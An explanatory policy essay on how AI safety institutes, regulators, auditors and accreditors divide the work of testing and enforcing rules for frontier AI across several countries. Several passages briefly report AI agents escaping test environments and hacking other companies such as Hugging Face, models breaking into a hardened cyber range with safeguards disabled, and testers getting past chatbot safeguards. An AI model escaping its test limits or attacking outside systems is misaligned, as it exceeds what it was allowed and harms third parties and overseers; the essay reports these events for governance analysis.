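# AI safety institutes, regulators and the accreditation of third-party AI evaluators

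## What do safety institutes, regulators, auditors and accreditors each do?

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes work mostly with frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

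A regulator is a public body with legal power to set binding requirements, investigate and punish. The British institute has none of those powers. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test or audit AI systems and are neither the developer nor the customer. Lawmakers increasingly want private auditors to check AI companies, roughly as accountants check a company's books. An accreditor decides which auditors are fit to do this.

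People easily confuse these roles. A manager who hears that a government institute tested a model may well conclude that the government approved it. The business magazine Raconteur noted that the British institute's arrival may have given buyers this kind of reassurance, and warned that they must still do their own checks on any AI service they use.

### From requirement to enforcement

The division of labour is easier to see in an ordinary product. Suppose a company wants to sell an electric kettle. Six jobs lie between the rule and its consequences:

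1. A legislature or regulator sets the requirement: a kettle must not start a fire if it boils dry.
2. Engineers, usually on a standards committee, write the test standard. They turn the requirement into a procedure with numbers in it: switch the kettle on empty, leave it for a fixed time, measure how hot the base gets.
3. A laboratory runs the test and records a temperature.
4. A certifier issues the verdict that this model of kettle meets the standard.
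5. An accreditor vouches for the laboratory and the certifier, having examined their staff, instruments and independence.
6. A regulator enforces the rule, by ordering shops to withdraw a dangerous kettle or by fining its maker.

The laboratory's work corresponds to an AI evaluation, which tests what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Both produce findings, such as the temperature the kettle's base reached, but a finding alone does not determine whether a product may be sold. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements, so it is not possible until someone has stated them.

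An auditor checks a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that is not public. For the kettle, the auditor would visit the factory and read the complaints file and the purchasing records. From the purchasing records, the auditor would see whether the factory had switched to a cheaper thermostat since the laboratory tested its sample.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. A licence is legal permission from a government to carry out checks, and the government can withdraw it. A government may require accreditation before it grants a licence, but an excellent laboratory can lack a licence, and a ministry can license a laboratory after only a cursory look. Accreditation and licensing both apply to the organisation doing the checking, so neither shows that a particular product, such as a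 kettle, is safe.

One body can do several of the six jobs. For many low-risk goods, the law lets makers test their own products and declare the results. Much of the dispute about AI oversight is over which jobs one body can safely combine.

### One AI case, step by step

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports the results of the institute's hardest cyber test so far. Zero Energy is a "cyber range", an artificial company network that models can try to break into without harming anyone. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier ranges had a deliberate weak spot for the model to find, but this one had none. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke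 in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute's test produced a strong finding about the models' underlying ability, under stated conditions. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the institute's team cautioned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with safeguards on. The researchers also admitted, in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though not login credentials. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence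 agency, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

So who did the six jobs?

OpenAI set the requirement, to the extent there was one. Its Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI defined the framework's "Critical" cyber threshold without Parliament's involvement. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

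The institute then wrote and ran its own test, Zero Energy. Because OpenAI wrote the definition of the threshold and the institute built the range, whether success on Zero Energy amounts to reaching the threshold is a matter of judgement. The test fits the definition closely but not exactly, since OpenAI's definition requires an attack from start to finish and the models in Zero Energy started partway through. The institute is suitably cautious, saying, as Constantin reports, that its results "support" OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold.

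OpenAI came closest to giving a verdict when it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at the model's launch in November. The institute had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and published its results about two weeks after the launch. It issued no certificate, and the statement it backed was that the models are dangerously capable, which is nearly the opposite of saying they are safe to sell. Agreement was easy because a company has less reason to exaggerate the danger of its product than to play it down, although a reputation for powerful models has its commercial uses. The case does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had rated its model lower and the institute had disagreed.

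Accreditation played no visible part. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of the range, but an accreditor would have examined the institute itself.

That leaves enforcement, and in Britain nobody could have enforced anything on the strength of this finding alone. OpenAI had let the institute in by choice: in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee on business and science listed the gaps in British law, and the Society for Computers & Law, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, summarises its list. Britain has no statutory power to obtain access to models, no legal thresholds for unacceptable risk, and no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment. (Other jurisdictions have rules of their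 own for the same models.)

OpenAI decided for itself what should follow from the rating. It reported, for instance, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own test set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't check that figure against the institute's December results, because the testers had turned the safeguards off.

A finding without legal force can still change a product. OpenAI says that in 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, and that this work made its products more secure. In April 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK institute had tested over 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI and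 the British government both favour the voluntary arrangement, and neither account includes how often developers did nothing about a finding. By September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, was asking Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

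### Why the UK institute does not certify

The institute has refused to call any model safe since it was founded. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. In defining an evaluation, the paper said it was not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for deployment.

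This is partly a choice about roles, with developers keeping the decision to release and the responsibility that comes with it. The other reason is scientific. In its 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

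Nobody has a list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail, as engineers have for a kettle, and what a tester gets out of a model depends heavily on the tester's effort. Better prompts, extra training or software tools around the model can all bring out abilities that a plain test misses, and users will go on finding such improvements after release. The institute acknowledged that it was still a long way from being able to claim that its tests drew out the most a determined, well-equipped person could. It had also found that performance in one area of cyber security is a poor guide to performance in another, and it raised the possibility that future systems might be manipulated to fail particular tests. In 2024 the institute estimated that a light, automated round of testing would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, but it had little confidence that such a round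 would measure the most a model can do. The deepest testing took several weeks.

These difficulties stem from the fact that failing a task doesn't prove a model incapable of it. A model that breaks into a network 12 times out of 12 has shown that it can. When GPT-5.6 Sol fails every time, the tester knows only that it failed in this test, with these tools and this budget. A safety certificate would have to rely on failures like Sol's.

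This argument is sound, but it applies only to a very ambitious certificate, one that declares a system safe. Certification ordinarily means only that something meets stated requirements, and those requirements can be narrow. A certifier could attest that a developer ran the tests it had promised to run, or that it protects its models against theft to a given standard, without judging whether the models are safe overall. The main obstacle to narrow certificates is that somebody has to state the requirements first.

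The institute's refusal still appears to stand, at least in practice. The AI Security Institute now describes itself as a research organisation that tests models, informs policymakers and supports companies' safety decisions, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the old statement. Ministers have described its job in similar terms since the change of name. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, one wrote that the institute would build up scientific evidence about the most serious risks, and distinguished this from the government's work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely. Narayan's answer of April 2026 also described the institute's role as building an evidence base. The December report is consistent with this role, since it gives a finding and a list of conditions but no pass mark.

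The scientific reason for it is now two years old, and the Zero Energy episode suggests that better tests have not weakened that reason. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said the team had expected the range to last much longer, but the models beat it the first time anyone tried. This is a problem for certification because a certifier needs a standard that stays useful for a while.

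The institute's role may be shifting. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, and announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. An institute that drafts standards is closer to certification, because it supplies the standards that certifiers have so far lacked.

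According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee wants ministers to decide what risks are acceptable, the institute to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, to enforce the limits. The clearest argument for having one body both test and regulate is that in December the institute had evidence of a serious capability but no power to act on it.

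That regulator could also require independent verification of developers' safety claims. Private firms would presumably do much of this work, and some already do. The private security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in the firm's main test suite, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's results point in the same direction, which is some reason to believe both. But a reader who had only the firm's report would have to take its competence and its independence from the developer largely on trust, which raises the question of who should vouch for such firms.

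## Why keep a safety institute separate from the regulator?

A safety institute is one body that could vouch for private evaluators, since it employs people who can judge their work. It could do this only if companies and other governments trusted it to be neutral, and many of its supporters think it would lose that trust if it had a regulator's powers. The first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, all started without such powers, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

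In Britain, the separation is partly a result of timing. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to understand the risks first and use what it learned to inform later regulation. That regulation has not arrived, so there is not yet a regulator alongside the AI Security Institute.

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), by the Tony Blair Institute and a group of academics, is the main British statement of the case for separation. It recommends that Parliament make the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, which the government would fund but not run from day to day. The institute would be a technical body without regulatory powers, like the US standards agency NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The paper claims that such powers would undermine the institute's trusted position and its productive relationship with industry,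 but gives little explanation of why. At least four arguments could support this claim, some better than others.

### Would companies share less with a regulator?

The argument from candour runs as follows:

1. An institute needs early access to models and frank accounts of their faults, and developers control both.
2. A developer will share less with a body that can punish it for what it shares.
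3. Therefore an institute that cannot punish will learn more than one that can.

A company that expected a fine for every fault found in its models would have some reason to limit testers' access to them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how British testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. After such a test, the team tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the fault and reports back.

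But companies fear penalties no matter who imposes them, so if a separate regulator can act on the institute's findings, sharing information with the institute is nearly as risky as sharing it with the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's own plan has this problem. Under it, the AI Security Institute would report publicly on whether developers comply with binding rules, and ministers could impose penalties based on its evidence.

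A defender can reply that the law can limit what passes between the two bodies, as it has in American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, began asking pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots had reason not to confide in the body that could take away their licences, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has received the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Separation helped there because it came with a rule limiting how the FAA could use the reports. Removing names would work less well in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and a report about a leading model would be easy to trace to one of them.

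So the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the regulator should not see what developers voluntarily tell the institute in confidence. It does not justify denying the institute a legal right to inspect models, because the institute could have that right without the power to punish developers.

### Findings from a body with no rules to defend

A second argument concerns whether outsiders will believe what the institute publishes:

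1. A body that writes or enforces a rule has a stake in the rule looking adequate.
2. A test may show that a model is dangerous even though it obeys the rule.
3. A body with that stake has a motive to play the result down, and outsiders know this.
4. Therefore findings are more credible from a body that has no rules to defend.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), which argues for a voluntary US testing agency, gives NIST's facial recognition testing as an example. Since 2017, NIST has tested software that developers voluntarily submit and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. NIST doesn't approve any of this software, so it loses nothing by ranking a product low.

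However, safety institutes can also come to have work of their own to defend. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the British institute to concentrate on developing standards, and the British institute is now preparing international ones. If a model meets those standards and then causes a disaster, the institute will be embarrassed much as a regulator would be, though probably less so, since it did not approve that particular model.

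Dependence on developers for access is a more serious weakness, because it results directly from the lack of legal powers. A voluntary institute that publishes a harsh report may not see the developer's next model, whereas a regulator with a right of entry can criticise a developer without losing access. The British testers have still found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The New York Times, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever softened their reports of such gaps.

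### Is a research body better at hiring?

The hiring argument for separation assumes that few people can test frontier models well and that those people would rather do research than enforcement. If both are true, an institute will recruit better testers if it has no regulatory powers.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In support of the second, *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, reports that the British institute has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) also credit the institute with attracting top technical talent to government at lower salaries than companies pay.

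This shows that a well-funded research body can hire, but not that legal powers would have put these people off. The American institute has no regulatory powers either, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. (The agency now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Money probably matters more than legal status. Mint also reports that many of the British staff want more government intervention in AI, which suggests that the power to intervene would not drive them away.

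The hiring argument looks like the weakest of the four. Enforcement would change researchers' daily work, since they might have to prepare evidence for appeals and wait for lawyers before publishing. But a regulator could run a laboratory whose staff did neither of these things.

### Working with other countries

Governments regulate AI differently, and some barely regulate it. Two technical bodies can still agree on how to run a test, because agreeing on a method does not commit either country to a rule. An institute without legal powers therefore seems easier for foreign bodies to work with than a regulator.

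The Tony Blair Institute proposed that, under such partnerships, Britain should not repeat public-safety tests already done in another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which governments agreed at the AI summits of 2023 and 2024. This would save effort and ease developers' fear that their secrets might leak if several governments had access. Britain now has potential partners, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to its safety institute in ten other countries, often set up with British help.

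Regulators also cooperate across borders. The Tony Blair Institute's own paper notes that the American and British medicines regulators have entered into mutual recognition procedures for medical devices. Politics has also proved a bigger obstacle than differences in law. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The British institute has no power to punish anyone, but that did not protect it. It was testing new models again by October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Narayan, the AI minister, accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long such access will last.

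Researchers had given MPs the same warning in July (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's paper, took part in the discussions in Westminster.

A British regulator might not have done better, since the firms and their models are mostly in the United States and a developer can decline to sell in Britain. The remaining argument for a separate institute is fairly modest. Technical bodies can share methods more easily than regulators can, but access to models depends on the goodwill of companies and their home governments.

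### What an institute without powers cannot do

The case against separation starts with the testers' limited access to models. *Safety first?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued that voluntary access was already starting to break down, and that even companies that granted it usually let testers only send prompts to a model. The testers could not examine the training data, which makes it harder to judge whether a model might have abilities that no one has looked for. Small changes to a product built on a model can also override its safety features, so a company might offer one version for testing and sell another.

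*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report calling for a new British regulator, points to gaps beyond access. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. Such a disagreement would be the hardest test of an institute, and Zero Energy did not involve one.

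A legal right of access would not settle such a disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on an American framework that would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

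The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that a testing regime is meaningful only if someone has the legal power to refuse approval. It compared the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and no regulator can reject a drug. This overstates the point, since developers have fixed faults found by government testers who had no such power. But the developers chose which faults to fix, and fixing a security hole is a much smaller concession than cancelling a launch. There is no evidence from voluntary testing that an institute can persuade a company to cancel one.

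Separation can also weaken the regulator. A regulator without its own testers must rely on the institute, on contractors or on the company it regulates, and it can't easily tell when the institute's advice is wrong. Britain was heading towards this in 2024. That year, the Tony Blair Institute compared the £10 million the government had set aside to build up existing regulators' abilities with £400 million for the AI Security Institute until the end of the decade.

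Finally, each body can leave a risk to the other. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Regulators could in principle take up bias, but a few months earlier the Tony Blair Institute had named algorithmic discrimination among the risks that many regulators lacked the money and expertise to handle.

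One proposed remedy is to merge the institute with the regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the AI Security Institute into the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards, and the European Union's AI Office already combines testing and enforcement. A merged body would have both enforcement powers and testing expertise. But it could still neglect risks, because two of its departments could each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. A legal duty on a named body would do more to prevent this, whether or not the institute and the regulator merge.

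### How far apart are the two think tanks?

The Tony Blair Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagree less than it first appears. The Tony Blair Institute wanted existing regulators to do most of the enforcing, thought that a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary, and suggested that ministers could hold interim powers to penalise developers. It objected to giving the testers responsibility for enforcement. The contributors it lists include a co-founder of Anthropic and policy staff from Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, though it notes that contributing did not mean endorsing every point. Companies have an interest in keeping their testers powerless, so their involvement is a reason to check the arguments, but not to dismiss them.

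The think tank had earlier been keener on combining the roles. Its plan for a body named Sentinel, described in the forum post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, centred on an elite public laboratory that would develop both ways to examine and control advanced systems and approaches to regulating them. Its more recent work has concentrated on how governments can use AI. The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026) reports that a September paper by Keegan McBride, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, calls for AI-assisted intelligence and policy testing at the centre of government. The article mentions no change in the think tank's view of the safety institute.

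In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI Security Institute and the regulators it worked with to have powers to obtain models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. It also wanted the testers to work with sector regulators on AI products in use, because a model's behaviour in a laboratory reveals little about a product built on it, such as a medical service. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected its proposals to be expensive too, and suggested that fees or levies on industry might have to fund them.

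Since then it has pressed harder on the question of powers. In August 2025, MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that it had set five tests for a British AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means and what regulators could do to intervene. Its July 2026 report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praised the AI Security Institute's technical capacity but found it disconnected from regulatory action. The report proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears. This looks like a step towards the Tony Blair Institute's division of labour, since it gives a regulator the powers that the 2024 version had given partly to the testers. In October, when ministers announced further measures on AI threats,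 the Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the measures contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

The remaining reason to keep a safety institute separate from the regulator is mostly timing. In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute thought that the science was too young to require a new regulator immediately, and that current systems posed limited risks to national security. The second reason is much weaker now, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a hardened network on every attempt.

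### The accident investigator and the aviation regulator

The United States has kept air crash investigation separate from aviation regulation for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. It moved the board out of the department through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an investigator might have to criticise the department's own decisions.

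Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA, it can publicly fault the regulator but cannot make it act. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the NTSB recommended fire detection and suppression equipment for holds of that type. The FAA declined to require it, saying the benefits did not justify the expense. In May 1996 a fire broke out in such a hold on ValuJet Flight 592, and the crash killed all 110 people on board. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the causes, alongside failures by the airline and its maintenance contractor. The FAA ordered the change in 1998.

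The FAA would be unlikely to write that sentence about itself, so the case supports the argument about credibility. It also supports the critics, because the investigator had identified the danger eight years before the crash and could not make anyone act on it. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for a refusal. That puts the refusal on record for courts, journalists and legislatures, but it doesn't ensure that safety equipment such as smoke detectors is installed.

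The crucial difference from current British practice is that the NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence. It cannot fine an airline or ground a fleet, but it does not need a company's consent to investigate. American law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The NTSB is therefore a good precedent for an institute without regulatory powers, but not for one that relies on voluntary cooperation. Its task is also easier in one respect, because an airliner crash is obvious, whereas a safety institute is supposed to find dangers in advance.

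### What Congress split in 1974

The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission seems to warn against combining roles. A 1954 law required the commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. Its regulatory staff got much of their safety research from a division that mainly developed reactors. At hearings in 1972 and 1973 on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, researchers from the commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about its official position. Congress abolished the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency.

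But the conflict Congress addressed in 1974 was between promoting an industry and regulating it. The act that separated those roles also gave the new regulator its own research office, so that it would no longer depend on the promoters for its evidence. This makes the act a better precedent for keeping testers inside a regulator than for separating them from it.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator despite the split.

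### Independent of whom?

"Independence" can mean separation from the regulator, from ministers or from industry, and a body can have one without the others. In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, vice-chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), before his term ended. This made the board less secure from the president but did not change its separation from the aviation regulator, the FAA. The board also relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help in its investigations, so it is not fully independent of industry.

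The AI Security Institute doesn't regulate anyone, but it is close to ministers. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name and narrower focus in a speech in Munich. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publicised the change in the same release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. A ministry that seeks a developer's investment while running the body that tests that developer's models has a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's problem. 10 Downing Street reported that in November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. Publishing it served the public well, but a prime minister who can ask for a letter's release could presumably also prefer that it stay private.

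A law could give a safety institute more independence from government without creating a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the institute to have operational freedom and limited political control. It warned that the government had promised independence to an earlier advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and never delivered it. Parliament's human rights committee has since called for the AI Security Institute to be put on a statutory footing and given a stronger role, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee also wants a single independent oversight body that can impose sanctions.

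Independence from industry depends on money, staff and access. Taxpayers fund the British institute, and Mint counts the institute's freedom from commercial conflicts of interest among its main strengths. The institute's recruits from the big developers bring knowledge it could hardly get elsewhere, but also old loyalties and perhaps hopes of going back. Access is the greater worry, since a developer can withdraw it. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of testing. A legally required levy would avoid the risk of a developer withholding a voluntary fee after a bad report.

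## How have governments divided testing from regulation so far?

As of December 2026, governments differ on who tests frontier AI and who acts on the results. The British and American institutes test models with the developers' consent and cannot impose penalties. The European Union has put testing and enforcement in one office. South Korea has written its safety institute into law but left enforcement to a ministry.

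| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | AI Security Institute | CAISI | AI Office | AI Safety Institute |
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute | AI Act | AI Basic Act |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission | State electronics research institute |
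| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10–15 million | Part of the Commission's | Part of the research institute's |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right | Voluntary, though the ministry can investigate |
| Power to enforce | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw models and fine developers | None, but the ministry can order corrections and fine |
| Private evaluators | A separate government programme supports them | Can sign voluntary agreements with them | Can appoint outside experts to test for it | The ministry can support private certification |

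### Britain's institute has no statute

No Act of Parliament defines the AI Security Institute's job. Ministers were therefore able to rename it and narrow its work in February 2025 without a vote, and could do so again.

The think tank CEPA lists the institute's recent access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also reports that the institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed before releasing the model in 2025. When Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that got to assess it, and it published an evaluation within a week. (The article's author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google is one of the companies whose models the institute tests.)

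Funding helps explain these results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. It also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that resources matter, though CAISI may have reported findings that the companies or the government chose not to publish.

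The British government has a separate programme for private evaluators. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, in which it promised a consortium to work on professional standards and an £11 million innovation fund. The department also runs the institute, but the institute's testers have no formal say over which private firms are fit to do similar work.

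### The European Union tests and enforces in one office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and require access to it, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these demands by restricting a model's sale, withdrawing the model from the market, or fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

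The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Hugging Face incident, which prompted a committee chair in Britain to write to a minister, may lead to a fine from the Commission.

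However, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts this kind of internal testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the EU has a strong legal right over models on the market but a weak one over models still in the laboratory. The British institute has no legal rights over models, yet it regularly tests them before release. A statutory power of access can therefore cover less than a good voluntary agreement, depending on how legislators drafted the statute.

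It is too early to say whether developers will be less candid with the AI Office than with a tester that cannot fine them. The office has had its full powers for four months and has not yet penalised a developer. The Commission also funds and promotes European AI, which gives the office a mild form of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove from nuclear regulation in 1974.

### South Korea and Singapore

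South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for a safety institute that the government had already opened in 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. It can investigate companies and order them to correct violations, but the largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. On paper, this is close to the arrangement the Tony Blair Institute wanted for Britain. But a fine that small would hardly matter to a frontier developer, so South Korea's experience does not yet show how the arrangement works when more is at stake.

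Singapore placed testing further from government, in a university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The country has no general AI law for a regulator to enforce. In 2025, a foundation set up by its media and technology regulator ran a pilot that paired specialist private testing firms with companies using generative AI. The government acted as a broker and did not license any of the testers.

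### CAISI's agreements and budget

The American institute, now CAISI, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the companies later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

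CAISI's count of 40 is not comparable with the roughly 30 models that the much larger British institute had tested, because evaluations vary so much in depth. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting, Sexton (2026) judges CAISI's budget too small to assess models systematically.

Published figures for CAISI's budget vary because of a loan. Congress appropriates $10 million a year. According to Transformer, a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

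CAISI has no statute either. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing but had passed none. Its current mandate is on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre adopted in autumn 2026. The page describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing and gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It also allows the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, which is the closest it comes to overseeing the evaluators.

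### The June 2026 order moved the classified tests elsewhere

The word "unclassified" in that mandate matters because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a second testing system, for the cyber abilities of advanced models, in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests.
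2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems first.

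The three lead agencies only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent. On the most sensitive question, NIST, a standards agency that publishes its methods, thus gave way to the NSA, an intelligence agency that keeps its methods secret. There is a reasonable case for this, since the NSA knows more about attacking networks than NIST does and a public test of hacking ability can also serve as a guide for hackers. CISA is a stranger choice. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

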